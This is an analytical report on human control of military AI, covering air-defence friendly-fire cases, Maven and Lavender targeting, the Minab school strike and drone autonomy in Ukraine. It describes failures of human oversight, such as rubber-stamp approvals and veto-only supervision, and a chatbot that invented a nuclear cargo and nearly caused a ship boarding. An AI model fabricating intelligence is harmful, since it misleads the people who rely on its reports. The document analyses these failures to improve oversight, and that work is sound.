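Suppose a program scores each plan by its percentage chance of success, minus a deduction for each aircraft it puts at risk. Plan A has a 90% chance of success and risks four aircraft, while plan B has an 80% chance and risks one. With a deduction of two points per aircraft, A wins 82 to 78. With five points, B wins 75 to 70. A commander who cares about crews but has never seen the deduction may approve A without knowing how narrowly it won. The goals are the commander's own only if the commander or an authorised deputy sets such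 weights, or at least sees how changing them affects the ranking.

Some goals can't be expressed as a score. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) discusses COA-GPT, an experimental program for drafting courses of action, and warns against relying too much on metrics. For example, vehicles destroyed in a village are easier to count than the village's willingness to cooperate, which may matter more to the campaign.

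*Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, published by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, asks whether control is meaningful if an operator approves a decision by a neural network whose reasoning nobody can follow. For planning, part of the answer is that an officer can check a plan without understanding how the program found it, for example by calculating whether a tanker has enough fuel to reach the meeting point. But the officer can't tell from the finished plan whether the program discarded a better one.

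A commander can ask human staff why they discarded an option. Software could record every plan it rejected, but a commander won't read 290 of them. A more practical approach would be for staff to check a small random sample and for the software to show the best plan of each distinct type, including one that uses no force. A legal adviser may also need to see rejected plans that were expected to cause less civilian harm, because the duty to take feasible precautions applies to the choice of methods.

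Whether a commander may also let the software carry out a plan is a separate question. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover planning software. Delegation is easiest to justify when delay would do harm and the action is easy to undo. If a runway closes and a program sends a tanker to the wrong airfield, the mistake wastes fuel. A strike can't be undone, and some movements are harder to undo than they look. Troops can drive back from a border, but the other side may already have mistaken their approach for an attack.

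The US Army is considering a "risk continuum" for AI agents that defend its networks, Breaking Defense reports. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's cyber adviser, suggested that the military might accept more risk during a wave of cyberattacks in wartime than in peacetime. That makes sense for blocking hostile traffic, but applying it to troop movements would loosen human control in a crisis, when a misunderstood movement is most dangerous.

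Commanders could delegate more safely by approving a plan together with the assumptions it depends on, such as the weather, the position of friendly units and the rules of engagement. The software would carry out the plan only while those assumptions held, and would otherwise stop and request approval again. In a scenario like the one in July 2026, changing the rules of engagement would cancel every approval that relied on the old ones.

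## Combat records: air and missile defence

Air-defence crews have relied on standing approvals of this kind for more than 40 years. Before an attack starts, they set the conditions under which a system may fire, because a ship may have only about 32 seconds between a supersonic missile's appearance on the horizon and its impact. John Hawley, a psychologist who began working on the US Army's Patriot missile system in the late 1970s, writes in a 2017 report for the think tank CNAS that Patriot was one of the first American weapons able to use lethal force with little direct human oversight. Air defence has therefore produced the longest combat record of autonomy that speed made necessary, including several mistakes that officials investigated.

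### From radar echo to missile

Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Patriot does the same for a battery on land, and the Phalanx gun is a ship's last defence. All three go through similar steps:

1. Detection. The radar picks up echoes, and the computer joins them into a track that shows where an object is and how it is moving.
2. Classification. The computer, the crew or both work out what the object is and whose it is.
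3. Ranking. The computer puts the threats in order, for example by how soon each would hit.
4. Engagement. The system assigns a weapon and fires, and the radar then shows whether the target is still flying.

Classification causes most of the problems. A fighter returning to its carrier flies towards the fleet, as an attacker would, so its movement alone may not show which it is. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes the other evidence available to a ship. Ships send aircraft a coded radio challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which only friendly aircraft can answer correctly. Aircraft also report their position over a data network called Link 16, and operators can sometimes recognise a plane by its radar emissions. Before any missile launch, the ship automatically sends a final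 IFF challenge, and a correct answer blocks the shot.

A missing reply proves much less than a correct one, since the aircraft's transponder may be broken or the ship's computer may lose the reply. Commanders therefore have to decide beforehand how to treat unknown aircraft, and this choice can matter as much as the system's operating mode. According to Eyer, ships under attack must shoot down anything they have not positively identified as friendly. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former US fighter pilot described a stricter rule for pilots. A pilot who gets no friendly reply should go and look at the other aircraft, and may attack only if it shows hostile intent. When information is missing, the ships' rule endangers friendly aircraft, while the pilots' rule lets some enemies through.

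The modes differ mainly in what happens if the operator does nothing:

| Mode | What the system does | What the operator does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks and displays objects | Chooses a target and fires | No shot |
| Semi-automatic | Also ranks threats and proposes engagements | Approves each engagement | No shot |
| Automatic | Also fires at whatever meets preset criteria | Watches and can stop the engagement | The system fires |

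Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode. Phalanx crews can let the gun fire by itself or make that decision themselves. On an Aegis ship, officers write rules about features such as speed, altitude and course, and choose how much the system may do by itself when a track fits a rule. Crews can also vary the mode by target, for example by leaving ballistic missiles to the automatic mode and approving each shot at an aircraft. US policy exempts supervised automatic defence of ships and bases from senior review if it targets only equipment.

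An operator may still be able to save a target after launch. In American procedure, the order to hold fire includes destroying missiles already in flight, while the order to cease fire lets them continue.

### The *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which had an early version of Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board.

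The Navy's investigators compared the crew's reports with Aegis's recordings, which showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian transponder code. But the crew believed they were watching an F-14 fighter descend to attack them, as the naval analyst Steven Wills told the American Homefront Project (2025), a public-radio reporting group. The investigators blamed stress and expectation. Once somebody had called the plane an F-14, others interpreted what followed as confirmation. The display also made the mistake easier, because operators had to compare successive altitude readings during a battle to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

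Less human control could have saved the airliner, but only with suitable rules. A computer programmed to spare climbing aircraft with civilian codes would not have fired, whereas one programmed to attack anything approaching the ship without a friendly military reply would have. An extra person approving the shot would have helped only if they had read the altitude themselves instead of relying on the same mistaken reports. The correct information was already on board, so the crew needed a clearer display of it. Puscas argues more generally that an interface gives people control only if they know how to use it and can achieve their aims with it.

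Holding fire was dangerous too. In 1987 the crew of the frigate *Stark* did not fire at an approaching Iraqi jet, which launched two missiles that killed 37 of them. The crew had not put the ship's Phalanx in automatic mode. Someone who studied only one of the two disasters would draw the opposite lesson from someone who studied only the other.

### Patriot, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Patriot also mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which attacked the battery's radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

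The two shoot-downs began when Patriot's computer misclassified the Tornado as a missile designed to destroy radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Keeping people in charge of shots at aircraft gives little protection if the computer has already labelled the aircraft a missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005) identified three main weaknesses. Identification friend or foe (IFF) had worked badly, Patriot batteries could not combine their radar data with data from other sensors, and the system operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust its software. The Board concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. The Board called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*) and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve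 to fix it.

The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and their battery had no working link to its headquarters for a second opinion. More human control would therefore have required more than an extra approval step. Had the crew waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. But if the object had been a real anti-radar missile, it could have destroyed their radar and perhaps killed them while they waited. Better identification would have reduced both the risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft and the risk of waiting too long to fire at a missile.

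Patriot's automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack, in which most of what the radar detects is hostile. In Iraq, by contrast, the Board counted nine enemy missile engagements and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Suppose the computer mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile. That would produce about four false targets alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of all apparent missiles would be friendly aircraft. A crew that knew this would have good reason to question an alarm, even from very accurate software.

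### The *Gettysburg*, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The crew of one jet ejected just before a missile hit it. The other missile missed its target by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). The *Gettysburg* also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

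The Navy published its investigation a year later. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes several simultaneous failures. The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land, and a radar plane overhead had trouble with its own radar. Link 16 had repeatedly dropped out, and the IFF system was failing intermittently without the watch team knowing. The jets appeared as "unknown", and the crew took them for Houthi cruise missiles like those fired at the ships earlier that night.

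Eyer, who drew on informed contacts and wrote before the Navy released its findings, says several people knew the jet was friendly. One operator on the cruiser had received a correct IFF reply from it before the helicopter landed. Another recognised the jet by its radar and pressed a button to report this, but the message got stuck in the computer. Somebody on the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for the warning to get through. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the investigators also concluded that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the mistake.

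Another human safeguard also failed. The admiral in charge of the carrier's group supervised the cruiser through "command by negation", under which subordinates may act unless a superior stops them. This veto over another person has the same weakness as a veto over a machine. Someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio during the incident. The group's watch officer did not order the cruiser to stop for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute, so only a very quick order could have protected the second jet.

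Automatic firing would probably not have been safer with the same data and a rule to attack every unknown aircraft that approached. The safeguard that blocks a shot at a friendly aircraft works only if the ship's computer receives the aircraft's reply. A narrower rule might have helped, such as allowing the system to fire by itself only at objects faster than 500 knots. It would then probably not have fired at a jet slowing down to land, but it also could not have fired by itself at slow attack drones, which the ships also had to stop.

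Better information is the most convincing remedy here. The Navy found that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and it has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The people who already had the right information also needed to pass it on. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut the carrier group's planned ten-day exercise to two days, and the *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. Its crew had not helped plan that night's air strikes, so they did not properly understand when the jets would return.

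This supports the argument in Lewis's *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018) that militaries exercise human control throughout the process of using force, not only in the decision to fire. Lewis also asks whether international debates about AI in war focus on familiar fears and miss the main risks, much as BP did when it required employees to put lids on their coffee cups three years before the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

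The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", but added that people at several levels could have prevented it. The captain lost command of the ship the following month. Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fits only partly, because the vice admiral commanding the fleet also admitted failing to assess the accumulated risks of unreliable equipment and insufficient training. The short public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists poor teamwork and a lack of joint training as causes but omits the faulty equipment.

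### Successes and how to count them

The same defences have protected many people. On the night of the *Gettysburg*'s mistake, the carrier's group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, according to a US official cited in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. A chart in the Navy's investigation shows that the Houthis had tried to attack its forces more than 200 times since October 2023. They had not hit an American warship, although the missile that approached the *Gravely* came close.

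Turning such successes into a rate is difficult, because the result depends on what people count. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory described Patriot's friendly-fire rate in 2003 as unacceptable, at 18% of engagements. This matches two aircraft among 11 targets, the other nine being missiles. The same short war gives very different figures by other measures:

| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
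| Missiles destroyed, out of those Patriot engaged | 9 of 9, by the Army's account | 100% |
| Friendly aircraft, out of all targets engaged | 2 of 11 | 18% |
| Friendly aircraft shot down, out of all friendly flights | 2 of about 41,000 | 0.005% |

Each of these figures is correct, but none is enough on its own. A commander who wants to know whether Patriot stops missiles would also have to count the ones it never engaged. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* notes that the Army did not fully explain why Patriot failed to target several Iraqi missiles. A pilot would care more about the risk per flight, which was small on average but much larger near a battery with faulty IFF.

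Large attacks are also hard to assess. After Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024, the Israeli military said that it and its allies had stopped 99% of them. American officials later told reporters that about half of the ballistic missiles had failed on their own. The attack also combined drones that took hours to arrive with ballistic missiles that took minutes. The overall percentage is therefore a poor measure of how well automated systems and their crews handled the most urgent decisions.

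Governments also have reasons to keep details secret. Publishing every enemy hit helps the enemy aim the next attack, but if governments report only interceptions, their defences look better than they are. They may also be unsure whether a missile destroyed a warhead or hit debris. A missile fired at a false radar track over an empty sea may not appear in any public count, even though the system or its crew made a mistake.

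### Friendly fire in the Gulf in 2026

The war with Iran that began in February 2026 has produced more friendly fire, but so far little evidence about automated air defence. On 2 March, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. US Central Command first attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could suggest a ground-based missile battery. Within a day, people familiar with the case told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected a Kuwaiti F/A-18. Kuwait's forces were on edge because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in the country the day before the shootdowns.

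A Congressional Research Service report in May also named a Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026). Its October update, *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), mentions only friendly fire. By early December, the governments had not publicly explained how the pilot came to attack. If a fighter pilot was responsible, the case is mainly about human identification and is not a failure of Patriot or a similar system.

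On 4 December a US F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz after what Central Command called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The pilot survived. The full investigation is still under way, and Central Command has not said whether IFF, a computer's recommendation or the other crew's judgment caused the error. The Pentagon has since announced that it will replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting", according to Toropin (2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*).

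### Why accident reports give no error rates

Investigations can reconstruct how a mistake happened, including what was on a screen, who knew what, and which warning failed to reach the captain. But they can't show how often such mistakes happen, because investigators study only the engagements that went wrong.

Combat records can easily omit near misses. Central Command's first statement about the *Gettysburg* mentioned only the jet that went down, and the Navy published its findings about the second missile almost a year later, after details of the incident had leaked. Business Insider reports that a German warship fired at an American drone over the Red Sea in February 2024, but its missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar system malfunctioned. Both crews misidentified their targets, but a count of lost aircraft would include only the American case, because such a count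 depends on whether missiles hit as well as on how well crews identify targets.

The records also leave out uneventful engagements. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting in the region, and the Navy found the *Gettysburg*'s IFF problem "across the board". Other crews must therefore have worked with unreliable identification without shooting down an American jet. Some may have noticed an unknown aircraft and held their fire, while others may have had no friendly aircraft nearby to misidentify. Without knowing how many crews were in each group, researchers can't calculate how much a working IFF system or another week of joint training would reduce the risk of friendly fire.

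Stress raises the same problem. The crew of the *Vincennes* expected an attack, but so did crews that correctly shot down incoming missiles. To find out whether expecting an attack makes errors more likely, researchers would have to compare crews that made mistakes with similar crews that did not.

Navies could start to estimate these rates without waiting for more accidents. Aegis was already recording its tracks in 1988, and analysts could examine recordings from a random sample of ordinary nights. They could note how often friendly aircraft appeared as unknown, for how long, and what made the crew realise their mistake. They could also replay the recordings with the system in automatic mode and the missiles disconnected, and count how many friendly aircraft it would have attacked.

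## Combat records: targeting at scale and drones that lose contact

Air-defence crews have too little time for each decision. Officers who choose bombing targets usually have more time, but software can now give them hundreds of targets a day. A drone pilot may have enough time and only one target, but still lose the radio link before the drone reaches it. Public evidence on target volume and lost links is weaker than on air defence, because armies keep their targeting records secret and much of what outsiders know comes from unnamed officials or from companies that sell the software.

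### From sensor data to a list of targets

The Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, is the best-documented targeting program. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, describes it using Palantir's documents, public demonstrations and a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. A typical attack goes through these steps:

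1. Collection. Maven puts data from drones, satellites, radars, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 sources.
2. Detection. Image-recognition programs search the pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target.
3. Validation. An analyst confirms or rejects the program's label.
4. Matching. Maven ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could attack the target, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
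5. Order. An officer chooses a weapon, orders the strike in the same program and watches the result.

People decide at steps 3 and 5, so they are in the loop for both the label and the strike. But an analyst who confirms that a box contains a lorry hasn't established whose lorry it is. Buildings are even harder to assess, because their use may not be visible from above and analysts have to rely on intelligence records that may be years old.

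Maven's labels needed checking in the past. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data published in 2024, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no newer accuracy figure.

Maven also uses large language models, until now Anthropic's Claude. According to CSIS, these models appear to let analysts ask questions in ordinary language and to find patterns across thousands of detections. Klare (2026) adds in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can ask the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations, and rank them by importance. After an attack, it can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

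### Lavender in Gaza

The most detailed public account of how quickly people approve such targets concerns Israel. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a program that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. The army allowed its wide use after a check of several hundred names found it right about 90% of the time. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

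The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to verify independently that each target was lawful. The dispute is partly about wording, since a database that combines sources could also produce a score. The more important disagreement is over how analysts reviewed targets. The military described its rules and the officers described their practice, so both accounts could be true. Logs of how long each review took could settle this, but the military has not published any.

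If the officers' account is right, the review was almost useless against the most likely mistake, which was marking the wrong man. Checking that a target was male could only catch cases where Lavender had marked a woman. A 10% error rate among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 were wrongly marked, though the army did not attack everyone on the list.

A longer review was feasible. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, they take almost 6,200 hours, which 50 analysts could complete in about three weeks. Ten minutes might still be too short to establish whether someone is a militant, but it would at least let an analyst look at the evidence behind the score.

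### Maven in the 2026 Iran campaign

The American campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) gives a figure of 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours. Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video on 11 March that American forces had hit more than 5,500. The White House later counted more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

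Cooper also said that AI tools did in seconds work that had taken hours or days, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he didn't name the tools. Press reports identify them as Maven and Claude. Klare also cites senior officials as saying that Maven helped to identify priority targets and choose weapons.

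We can only infer how much of the pace was due to Maven. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Al-Monitor (2026) assumes that Maven played a central role, but reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available. A thousand strikes in a day could also include targets chosen earlier. In July the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) published a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the "preselected lists" used in the first attacks.

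### The school in Minab

One of the first day's targets was an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. The building had once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base.

Within two weeks, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the school strike. Officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* concluded that the early speculation about AI had been wrong.

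Later reports gave software a larger part. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. CNN's Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, relies on other unnamed sources. Together they describe at least five failures:

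| Reported failure | Reported by | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Databases listed the site as military, although walls had apparently separated the school from the base by 2017 | Torpey | Looking at a recent satellite image or the school's website |
| An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, in a system with no connection to the main targeting database | Torpey | Connecting the two systems |
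| Senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date | Cohen | Blocking strikes until someone had updated the record |
| Some users expected Maven to flag old or contradictory records | Torpey | Teaching users what Maven didn't check, or adding the check |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site, after cuts had reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one | Torpey | Keeping enough specialists |

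The New York Times's account and Bloomberg's are compatible. People had failed to update the record, Maven then recommended the site as a target for the first day, and nobody noticed the mistake. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, however, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and it has reportedly caught some already.

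The two accounts of the warnings are harder to reconcile, though both may be true of different people. If users were waiting for a warning that Maven never gave, better software might have saved the school. But two of Cohen's sources said that senior commanders had the warnings and went ahead for "expediency", in which case better software would not have been enough.

Either way, the attackers largely created the time pressure themselves. The officials told Bloomberg that preparing target lists now took minutes instead of hours, and that the pace of the opening attack left less time to confirm targets. Hitting many targets at once may have had a military purpose, but the building had stood there for years, so analysts could have checked it before the attack began.

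A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds in September to believe the United States had committed a war crime. It concluded that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible" to verify the target, the standard in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. The American government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon said that month that the incident was still under investigation.

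In a separate case, false intelligence from a language model nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship during the war, according to Schuler (2026) in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. Torpey adds that a special operations analyst had used a chatbot, which invented a cargo of nuclear weapon components bound for Iran. Comparing dates would catch an old record like the one for Minab, but to catch an invented claim, someone has to look for the original document or signal behind it and find that there isn't one.

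### Whether AI targeting reduces civilian harm

*Maven's dawn*, an analysis for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where American forces started using an early version of the system in December 2017. Civilian harm increased, although supporters of AI targeting expect the technology to spare civilians by giving officers better information.

This is evidence against confident claims of a benefit, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the increase. Which strikes used Maven is still classified, and the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017. To separate the two possible causes, researchers would need to compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules.

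Shabibi also describes a 2019 case from Syria that shows how a detection can lead to an attack even when people make the decision. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and has not released the results of a second review. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander still had to judge, during the raid, whether the people in it were a threat.

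### Is approval only a formality?

Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House told The National, in remarks quoted by Klare, that approving targets could become "a mere formality" because people rely on the machine's output. The laboratory experiments on automation bias make this plausible. The Cipher Brief raises the same concern about Ukraine's Avengers platform, whose output could exhaust the analysts who validate it.

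The military replies that AI gives people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that before such software, analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If a program did all the gathering, an analyst could in principle spend more than 30 times as long on analysis.

But armies can also use the saved time to cut staff. CSIS cites an assessment of US Army exercises in which about 20 people with Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. If Cukor's percentages applied to all 2,000, they would have spent 480 hours of an eight-hour day on analysis, while 20 people who did nothing but analyse would spend 160. Each target would get a third as much human thought, even though each analyst had far more time for it. Not all 2,000 were analysts, so the real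 difference may be smaller, but the example shows that an army can't get the full benefit of both smaller teams and more time for analysis. CSIS gives no error rates for either team.

A large number of targets alone doesn't make careful review impossible. After three weeks, the Iran campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. Checking each for ten minutes would take seven to eleven people, each working eight hours without breaks. Even two-hour checks would take 75 to 125 people, a small share of the roughly 50,000 service members Central Command had in the region. Trained analysts are much scarcer than soldiers, so finding enough of them would depend on how highly commanders prioritized review.

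Approval therefore becomes a formality when commanders use the time that software saves to attack more targets or employ fewer people, without protecting time for review. The reports on Minab suggest this happened on the first day of the war. They can't show how common it was among the other 13,000 targets, because investigators focused on one strike that had gone terribly wrong.

The Cipher Brief recommends treating approval rates near 100% under heavy workloads as a warning. This is useful, but a careful officer would also approve almost everything on a target list with very few errors, so armies would still need to plant errors in the lists to test whether reviewers catch them.

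Some remedies take little time. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) summarises proposals by Eli Talbert. The analyst who finds a target should not be the commander who authorises the attack. The software should hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgment, and the analyst should write a sentence explaining the decision. At 30 seconds each, 500 of these sentences would take a little over four hours. These steps would not have saved the school if everyone involved had consulted the same outdated record, so at least one reviewer should have to use a different source.

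### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Most depend on a radio link, and jamming, hills or the curvature of the Earth can cut it. The link is often weakest at the end of the attack, when the drone flies low and enters the area the enemy's jammers protect.

Terminal guidance is software that completes the attack after a person has picked the target. The pilot steers the drone by video until the target is visible, then marks it on the screen. The software then tracks the target by comparing each camera image with the previous one, and steers the drone towards it. The drone can continue its attack even if jamming cuts its link to the pilot. Under the Pentagon's definitions, such a drone is semi-autonomous because an operator selected the target.

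The pilot chooses a specific target shortly before the strike, which makes this one of the milder forms of autonomy. But the pilot can't cancel the attack once the link is lost. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres and 72 seconds to cover two kilometres. In 72 seconds, soldiers could surrender or a civilian car could stop beside the target. The software may also lose a vehicle in smoke and follow a similar one. Locking on from closer reduces these risks, but jamming may cut the link before the drone gets that close.

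Terminal guidance seems to make drones hit much more often. In a March 2025 report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation in the last part of the flight raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. At 15%, an army needs almost seven drones per hit, and at 75% it needs one or two. These are estimates from the field, and no controlled test appears to be public. The gain must also depend on jamming, because terminal guidance adds little where the link usually holds. A fair trial would send drones with and without the software against the same kinds of target on the same days, and would count hits on the wrong object separately.

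Terminal guidance doesn't reduce the number of people needed for each flight. *Defining Autonomy* puts the crew for a single strike drone at three to six. There is a pilot for each drone, someone who watches the sensor and jamming data, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. Terminal guidance instead saves labour by wasting fewer flights. With a crew of four, cutting the attempts from seven to two reduces the work from 28 person-missions to eight.

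Ukraine has strong reasons to make its drones more autonomous. The Cipher Brief reports that a Russian drone unit called Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone operators, and that one brigade lost up to 70% of its operators in a week. Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov wants operators to be able to fly drones from anywhere in the country, and eventually wants full autonomy.

Some Ukrainian manufacturers are more cautious about automatic targeting. One of them, Matviyuk, told Air Force Times that it finds fewer than half of the targets because the enemy camouflages them. It is much easier for software to follow a tank that a pilot has already found than to find the tank itself.

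### The V2U and the dispute over full autonomy

The Russian V2U is the best-known drone that is supposed to find its own targets. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, which has examined captured examples, said in 2025 that the drone can search for and select targets by itself. It carries a small but powerful computer and can navigate by comparing camera images with stored images of the ground, so it needs neither a pilot nor satellite navigation.

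The wreckage can show what equipment the drone has, but not whether software or a person chose the target in a particular attack. The agency also has an interest in stressing the danger. Russia hasn't published information that would let outsiders check how often the V2U selects targets on its own or how often it picks the wrong ones.

*Defining Autonomy* states that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy on board the drone, and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but it later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Both statements can be true only if they use different standards. CSIS uses "end-to-end autonomy" to mean that someone gives the drone a goal and the drone plans its route, navigates, finds and identifies the target and chooses how to strike. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon requires only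 that it select and engage targets without further human action. A drone that flew to a fixed area and attacked the first lorry it recognised would meet the Pentagon's definition but not CSIS's.

Ukraine may also have crossed the lower threshold. Wondrasek mentions unconfirmed reports that around mid-2024 a small swarm attacked near the town of Chasiv Yar without human input, but Kyiv denies using such systems. The Octopus interceptor is a clearer case because it destroys drones without approval for each one, although its targets have no people on board. Whether anyone has fielded full autonomy depends on whether interceptors count and how much of the mission the software must handle. The public evidence doesn't yet settle whether anyone has used full autonomy to attack people.

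In some operations, people can decide almost everything beforehand. Just Security uses Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, to discuss the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Ukraine's security service said that drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along planned routes. Bombers parked on a military airfield are unusually good targets for such software because, unlike a lorry on a country road, they are large, rarely move and have few civilians nearby.

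### New doctrine and a new command

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had approved a revised targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The text is not public, but Wondrasek quotes its reference to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and concludes that the doctrine moves people from initiating strikes to monitoring them.

That conclusion probably goes too far. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) also relays the Bloomberg report, but it describes such systems as a future possibility and says that people initiate actions under the current rules. According to Wondrasek, the doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior American military leaders, said the revision followed years of study.

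If the Pentagon did make this change, strikes would proceed unless a person vetoed them, instead of waiting for approval as they do now. At the first day's pace in Iran, one strike every 86 seconds, a lone monitor distracted for ten minutes would let about seven attacks go ahead unchecked.

In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS proposes that the next version of Directive 3000.09 apply its definition of an autonomous weapon to targeting software too, even if the software only commands other machines. This would close part of the gap in the current directive. But Maven would still fall outside the definition as long as an officer approved each strike, however quickly.

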